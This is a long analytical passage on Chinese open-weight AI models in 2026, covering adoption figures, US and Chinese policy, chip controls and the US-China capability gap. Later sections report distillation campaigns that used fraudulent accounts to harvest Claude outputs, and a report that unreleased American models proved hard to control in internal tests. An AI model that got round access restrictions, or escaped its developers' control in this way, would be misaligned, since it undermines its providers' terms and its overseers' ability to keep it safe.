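The timing also fits a political explanation, because President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July, between the two announcements. In that speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Lambert considered this a direct commitment to open models and knew of no earlier public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. The speech is more guarded than Lambert's reading suggests,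 since Xi mentioned open source only once, in the first of four points, and devoted the second to preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still finds the endorsement notable because observers had begun to doubt whether Chinese companies could keep publishing their models, given the cost of training them and the growing risks of release. She thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A joint congressional report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November goes further and calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital.

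State backing may well help companies bear the losses. But Chinese developers had been publishing weights on a large scale for eighteen months before Xi's speech, so Beijing seems to have endorsed a practice that companies had adopted for their own reasons. The state may have more influence from now on, since a developer that stopped publishing its weights would be going against the president's stated policy.

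### Signs of retreat

Some developers have become more restrictive. Moonshot's licence for K3 is stricter than the one for K2, and several companies now sell access to a model for ten days or more before publishing its weights. The delay is too short to be worth much commercially. The licence matters more because it gives Moonshot a claim on the revenue of large hosts for as long as they use the model.

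DeepSeek's accounts show why developers might want more control. The company had revenue of 475 million yuan, about $70 million, in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its total for 2025. It still lost 715 million yuan, although its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, according to the figures Nolan cites. Anyone may host DeepSeek's V4 models without paying, so open weights evidently don't prevent a developer from earning good margins on its own service.

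Lambert expects Chinese policymakers to accept such losses for now and seek profits once the models are widely used, as they did with cars and solar panels. The congressional report argues that this "monetization phase" has already begun. Developers are charging more for some uses of open models but have not abandoned them. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of K3.1 Pro on the day it had promised.

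### Downloads, tokens and paying customers

The most quoted adoption figures vary enormously because they count different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, year to March 2026 | 41% for Chinese models | Requests for model files | Hugging Face |
| Qwen downloads | More than 3 billion | Requests for model files | Rai |
| OpenRouter, one week in July | 57% of US firms' tokens for Chinese models | Text processed through one marketplace | Gordon |
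| Ramp's customers, July | 6.1% of those buying AI pay a platform that serves open models | Paying businesses | Nolan |

The 41% share was the largest of any country. Lv quoted it in August alongside the summer's new models, but Hugging Face had published it in March, before any of them existed.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's file. If a company's automated tests fetch a small model fifty times a day, they add 1,500 downloads in a month without adding a user. But a hosting company might download K3 once and serve thousands of customers.

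Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. One small model from an earlier year, which helps search programs compare texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Qwen's download total is therefore almost no guide to how many people use Qwen3.8-Max.

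Rai reports that Qwen reached three billion downloads in six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes that figure as a cumulative total across all platforms. Rai then compares it with Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million, which cover only Hugging Face in 2026. Qwen's count on the same basis was 2.045 billion, almost five times Google's, while Rai's comparison suggests more than seven times.

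Derivatives, which are models made by adapting an existing one, are better evidence of influence because making one takes some work. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to Constellation Research. The two figures probably differ partly because of how derivatives are defined. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 by a narrow definition and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". Many derivatives are the same model in another format. The August analysis found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen had made only 54 of them.

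OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach many models through one interface, measures actual use. In mid-July, its five most used models were all Chinese. The Chinese models in its top ten came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. None came from Alibaba, which leads in downloads by a wide margin. *The ATOM Report* found a similar split in the spring, with Qwen first in downloads and DeepSeek first on OpenRouter. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot have risen quickly. At the start of the year, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* still described adoption of their models as "quite limited".

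OpenRouter's data leaves out purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its customers are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model. Token share is also a poor guide to revenue. Suppose the Chinese models in that July week cost an average of $1 per million tokens and the others cost $15. With 57% of the tokens, the Chinese models would have accounted for 8% of the spending. Their developers might have received even less, because an American host can keep everything it earns from a model under a permissive licence.

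Heavy use doesn't show that a model is especially capable. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest public model in July, but it accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from the company. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

Ramp's records of its customers' purchases are the best evidence on paying businesses. The share using model-serving platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. In July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, and both shares were still growing. The 6.1% includes users of the American and European models that these platforms also offer, and excludes companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise concludes in its report that Chinese models are widely used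 across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track.

### American companies that use them

Several well-known companies say they use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service. Airbnb later said it uses "a limited number" of open models, which it runs through approved American providers. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said in June 2026 that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. DoorDash uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" in coding.

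These are the companies' own accounts, and all four, including Cursor's, concern either models older than K3 or unspecified versions. They show that Chinese models are good enough for a lot of routine work, but not that the companies have stopped using American models for harder tasks.

In August, the information company Thomson Reuters announced that it had moved document-review tasks from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen. The same month, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and has OpenAI as an investor, announced that it had trained its new model, Tenet, on top of K3. Harvey says Tenet beats both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. If so, a specialist can train an open model to outperform the leading closed models in one field. But that result reflects Harvey's training as well as Moonshot's, so it doesn't mean that K3 itself had caught up with the closed models.

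### What share prices can show

Investors responded to K3 by selling technology shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 1.6%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value and was briefly no longer the world's most valuable company. Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days.

Z.ai's shares fell far more than the chip index, although Z.ai is Chinese. K3 threatened other open-weight developers at least as much as it did American ones. Z.ai's shares had also risen more than 1,100% by mid-July. At its peak, the company was worth about $128 billion, some 1,200 times its previous year's revenue, so even a small change in expectations could move the price a long way.

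Chip shares fell because investors guessed that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips. Cheaper models could also increase demand, because more people can afford to use them. In late August, Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said demand was accelerating. Most of those sales must have come before K3, but they don't support the idea that open models had reduced demand.

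The market moves of 3 August are even harder to interpret. Investors had known for two weeks about Qwen3.8-Max's size and planned open release, and DeepSeek had updated V4-Flash the previous Friday, so a price change that Monday could reflect either model or neither. A week later, Meta's shares rose nearly 3% in premarket trading when it released Muse Glimmer, a far smaller open model that runs on a personal computer. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, which can change even when the gap between models doesn't.

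### The argument in Washington

American officials had been considering restrictions for a year before K3 came out. In 2025, the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Lambert quotes these details from an Axios report. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

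After K3's launch, the administration reportedly discussed banning Chinese open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options, such as limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using the models.

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, drew the opposite lesson from K3, arguing that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, while Chinese developers faced no such obstacles. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* presents his argument partly as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

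K3 supports only part of Sacks's argument. Its release shows that American rules can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a strong model, but not that regulation had slowed American developers, since the approval proposals he objected to were recent and not yet law. The government's brief suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 in June is better evidence for his argument. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 days later and advertised it as a model that no government could withdraw. George Chen of the consultancy Asia Group told Gordon that the suspension had "really backfired" by making countries such as Singapore and India unsure of American supply.

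Many American technology companies opposed a ban. On 24 July, Huang shared an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", whose signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, and later OpenAI. Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but disputed the letter's claim that open access helps defenders more than attackers. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the signatories had business reasons for their position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies such as the coding service Replit want cheaper models to build on.

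Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case on 10 August in an essay, "The Future is for Everyone". Reuters reports that he considered restrictions on foreign open models ineffective and wanted looser American rules on training data and on learning from other models' outputs. He published the essay on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, and the changes he proposed would have helped his company compete.

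Since then, the government has mostly left open models alone. In early August, the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By mid-October, it had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A Commerce Department rule of 16 November restricts Chinese companies' remote access to American chips but leaves Americans free to access Chinese models.

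Congress is focusing on government use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and models substantially derived from them. Neither was law when Zhou wrote.

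The rules on derived models could also affect companies other than the Chinese developers. Thomson Reuters might be unable to sell its Qwen-based document reviewer to a federal agency, even if the software ran entirely on American servers. A software company that wants both government and private customers would then have to maintain two versions or avoid Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee's report compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to pay to remove it. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing hardware in thousands of radio towers, but a company that has trained its product on Chinese weights would have to repeat much of that training. The report first recommends building a competitive American alternative.

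### How Beijing may tighten its rules

In the safety section of his speech, Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Schaefer therefore expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, also sees more emphasis on AI safety, which Chinese leaders used to leave to the end of their remarks or mention only in passing. Lu links the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier. So far, China's requirements for the underlying models are modest.

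In July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cited media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. She was unsure whether the motive was safety or keeping valuable technology at home. The motive matters to developers because safety concerns would probably lead to limits on models with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, while a wish to protect technology could affect any advanced model.

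The speech came in the same week as K3's launch, and Lambert took it as a sign that Chinese officials saw little danger in current open models. Lambert still expects them to act if they find a serious risk. Any new limits would come too late for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights are already public.

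## Computing power, copying and unreleased models

In July 2026, informed observers judging the same model, Kimi K3, estimated that China was anywhere from zero to eight months behind the United States. Their estimates differed partly because they were measuring different things. They also disagreed about three questions that tests of public models can't settle: how much computing power Chinese developers have, how much those developers copied from American models, and how strong the Americans' unreleased models are.

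### The July estimates

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went furthest, declaring the lead gone mainly because K3 had come first in Arena's front-end coding ranking and had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in text. Arena's rankings are based on user votes, which can't support such a broad claim. Axios also acknowledged that newer American models were coming and that K3 might have been built partly with American chips and American models' answers.

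Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China's AI gap with the US had shrunk from between six and eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Nathan Lambert estimated three to five months in Interconnects, down from six to nine. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the gap was at least four months and probably six. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), still put it at six to eight months.

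The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. He relied on math problems that a model answers in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. Post-training mostly improves what a model can do over many steps, so this kind of test is a better guide to the base model than an agent benchmark.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. K3 was about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which favours coding and agent work, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader one. It could also have been eight months behind in pre-training. If Chinese developers had caught up fastest in post-training, as Mowshowitz believes, one would expect the gap to be smallest in coding and agent work and largest in pre-training.

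The disagreement about causes is harder to resolve, and it affects forecasts more. If Moonshot AI caught up through better research, it can probably continue. If it relied on restricted chips, stricter enforcement could slow it down. If it relied on copying, it will always need a stronger model to copy.

### What is known about the chips

Nvidia needs a US licence to sell its most powerful chips, the Blackwell line, to Chinese companies. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve estimated that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, according to Just Security.

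On 22 July, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of getting round these controls. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, he wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The GB300 is a Blackwell product. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that Moonshot had also got round Chinese import controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, according to Schwartz of The Information.

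More detailed evidence appeared in November, when Bloomberg reported seeing financing documents for an August deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Blackwell B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, gives the price as 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. The servers' owner describes itself as a drone distributor and had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

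Even if the documents are accurate, the deal they describe doesn't explain how Moonshot trained K3. The company had already launched the model by August, and the deal covers only 256 chips, at eight per server. Training K3 on as much text as K2 would take about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustained a quadrillion operations a second, 256 of them would need more than a year. But each server could hold a copy of K3, so a purchase of this size makes more sense for serving customers or running experiments.

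Bloomberg estimated that the price was about four and a half times the American rate. At that price, $100 million buys as much computing power as $22 million would in the United States. Export controls can therefore hold a developer back even when it gets the chips, but they don't stop the trade. SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China, according to Stan.

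Less is public about the other developers. DeepSeek disclosed in 2024 that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have reduced capabilities for the Chinese market. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a comparable figure for V4, nor Alibaba for Qwen3.8-Max.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop this. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company.

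The rule took effect on 19 November. That week, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The timing suggests that renting chips abroad mattered to Moonshot and that the rule had an immediate effect. Any effect on its models will take longer to appear. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was seeking more Blackwell chips for K4, which would be much larger than K3.

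The shortage also led Moonshot to pause new subscriptions in July. Lambert points out that Chinese developers used to have fewer customers than American ones, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training. K3's popularity reduces that advantage, because chips serving customers can't train K4 at the same time.

### Whether efficiency can make up for the shortage

About a week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind drew attention to this line after the launch. She argued that a small, skilled developer can reduce the computing power needed to build a frontier model, even if it can't afford to serve one. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel then credited Moonshot's team and research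 with making up for much of its shortage of computing power.

K3 came close to the frontier without reaching it, so it didn't disprove SemiAnalysis' statement. The record so far fits a weaker version of the claim, that the shortage keeps Chinese developers behind but doesn't stop them from following closely.

The case for greater efficiency starts with Moonshot's limited resources. The company had roughly 300 employees when K3 launched, and Lambert says Chinese developers have raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked to them that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

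Capital is a poor measure of training efficiency, though. American companies spend much of theirs on serving customers, and a developer that learns from a competitor's answers avoids some costs without being more efficient. Somaia's example, Mooncake, is software that Moonshot built because it had too few chips, but it is mainly a system for serving models. It can free chips for training, but it doesn't reduce the computation that training requires.

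Lambert also argues that catching up is cheaper than leading. If a leader tries ten new training methods at $10 million each, finds one that works and spends $100 million on the final model, it spends $200 million in total. A follower that already knows which method worked might pay only for one trial and the final model, or $110 million, which is 45% less even if it is no better at research.

A follower has fewer proven ideas left to borrow as it gets closer to the leader. The ease of catching up therefore explains a steady gap of a few months better than it could explain China taking the lead. Lambert still thinks people should consider it more likely that China could lead, because its developers may also be more efficient at training.

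### How distillation works

Distillation is a more direct way to learn from a leader. A developer trains its own model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher:

1. The developer collects requests, such as asking for a repair to a faulty program.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It trains the student to predict each token of those answers.

In distillation, a 5,000-token answer gives the student model 5,000 predictions to learn from, whereas a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length might produce only one score. Distillation can therefore teach a skill with much less computation, provided the student's base model is good enough to learn it.

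The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new tasks for it. The student then learns partly from practice and can become better than its teacher at some tasks.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and the leading American developers' terms of service prohibit competitors from distilling their models.

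### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the company's first detailed accusations in February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated another 28.8 million, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are larger still:

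| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not a reliable ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

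OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, and the American government has supported the developers' claims. A White House memo in April, quoted by ASIS International, described coordinated campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and using it on Fable, according to Quartz (2026).

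On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, in a warning about distillation attacks. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

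The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 46 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the text Moonshot used to train K2. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could be very valuable in post-training.

An agent that takes 40 steps to complete a task produces 40 exchanges, so 23 million exchanges might represent fewer than 600,000 tasks. Not every exchange supplied a new example. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

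### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Outsiders can't examine these records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict them. The agencies' warning makes the accusations more credible, but some of their information may have come from the American developers.

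The accusation about Fable is weaker than the general one. Anthropic found only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class, and the attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, and was unavailable abroad for part of that time. Moonshot could have used it late in post-training, but hardly for the base model.

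As further evidence, McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, but Mowshowitz found that this happens only sometimes. Either way, the evidence is weak, because the web contains many conversations in which Claude gives its name. A model trained on web text can learn that answer without its developer sending Claude a request.

Anthropic's own accusations suggest another explanation. If Moonshot sent some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, a user who read "I am Claude" may have been talking to Claude. Running K3's downloaded weights on independent hardware rules this out, but an "I am Claude" answer there would still show only that some of Claude's text was in the training data, not how much or whether it made K3 more capable. McGuire also points to similarities between K3's language and Fable's. These are harder to dismiss as a single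 learned phrase, but they still don't measure how much K3 benefited.

The forwarding accusation also matters for testing hosted models, because a test through a developer's own API could measure the wrong model without the tester knowing. There is no public evidence that Moonshot forwarded benchmark questions, and since 27 July testers have been able to avoid the problem by testing the released weights instead.

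Moonshot did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment on Kratsios's accusations. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threat of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). American developers object to the fraudulent accounts and unauthorised use of their models, not to distillation itself, so the accusation isn't refuted by showing that the technique is common.

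### How much copying explains

Lambert wrote in July that distillation from closed American models had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", because Moonshot was evidently solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, argued more cautiously that distillation alone couldn't explain K3's results. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center also gave most of the credit to talent, infrastructure and resources, but compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which can raise scores more than understanding.

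K3's design supports Lambert's argument. Moonshot had to develop a new architecture, pre-train a much larger base model and make it run efficiently, and Claude's answers can't substitute for that work. K3 also ranked first in front-end coding, ahead of the Claude models it had supposedly copied, which suggests that Moonshot's own training was good.

But these arguments don't show that distillation contributed little to post-training. Lambert was also writing before Anthropic published its September figures. Moonshot probably wouldn't have gone to so much trouble if distillation didn't help, and Anthropic says it found substantial gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic's claim in February that apparent Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models is plausible for agent skills. The agencies' description of distillation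 as the core of the companies' strategy is harder to reconcile with how much work those companies did on architecture and pre-training.

Direct training and distillation are hard to separate as explanations for GLM-5.3's performance. Z.ai's security training greatly improved the model's hacking ability, which looks like a success for the company's own post-training. But according to Anthropic, Z.ai had collected solutions to security problems from another American developer's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade them. If that is right, direct training and distillation were parts of the same process.

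Moonshot could settle the question only by training K3 again without any output from American models and comparing the two versions. Nobody outside the company can do this at K3's scale, so estimates of how much that output contributed remain guesses.

Distillation also requires access to the model being copied. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it hasn't made available to the general public. If American developers keep more of their best models private, Chinese developers will have only weaker ones to learn from.

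### Counting the unreleased models

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. The starting date therefore affects how long Chinese developers took to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably passed the estimated level of Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale when it came out on 23 October:

| First use of Anthropic's model | Date (2026) | Months until K3.1 Pro |
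|---|---|---|
| Inside Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | 24 February | 7.9 |
| By selected organisations (Mythos Preview) | 7 April | 6.5 |
| By the public (Fable 5) | 9 June | 4.5 |

The figure counted from public release is more useful to a business that wants to buy the best available model, while the figure counted from internal use is better for comparing what the two countries' developers can build.

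The first public model above K3's level on Epoch's scale was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before K3. Counting Mythos Preview from its first internal use raises K3's minimum gap only slightly, to 4.7 months. The gap would increase more if OpenAI had also used GPT-5.4 Pro internally for weeks before release.

A fair comparison has to account for release delays in both countries. Moonshot used an early version of K3 for its own programming before launch, and Alibaba had a working preview of Qwen3.8-Max two weeks before opening the model to API customers. If Chinese and American developers held their models back for equally long, the delays would cancel out.

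By late November, the difference between public and private models was probably larger. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to control, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

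A stronger private model mainly increases the forward-looking gap. K3.1 Pro is an estimated eight points behind Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on Epoch's scale. At 14 points a year, Moonshot would need about seven months to reach that level. If an unreleased model were six points better than Fable 5.2, Moonshot would need twelve months to match it. Six points is only an example, because neither company has published scores for these models.

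The new model wouldn't change the backward-looking gap, because American developers would still have passed K3.1 Pro's current level on the same date. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing new models, public rankings could show China catching up with and then overtaking the United States while the real gap was growing.

### When a month of progress becomes larger

The American developers may also be moving faster than their public releases suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the increase to AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying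 it could help other developers speed up.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and both sides have been gaining 14 points a year. The leader then doubles its pace to 28, while the follower continues as before:

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Backward-looking gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 143 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 164 | 150 | 14 | 6 |
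| 12 | 178 | 157 | 21 | 9 |
| 24 | 206 | 171 | 35 | 15 |

The gap in points doubles in the first half-year, but the gap in months doesn't change, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before speeding up. A backward-looking estimate therefore reflects an acceleration only after a delay, so a stable gap of several months in late 2026 doesn't show that Chinese developers have kept up with the new pace.

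If the follower also doubled its speed after six months, it would remain six months behind, but the gap would be 14 points instead of seven. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3 in July, writing that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

Chinese developers can use AI in their research too. Moonshot used an early version of K3, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study new architectures. But Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger private models and more chips for testing the resulting ideas. If AI-assisted research depends heavily on either, the shortage of computing power will hold Chinese developers back more than it did when people did most of the work.
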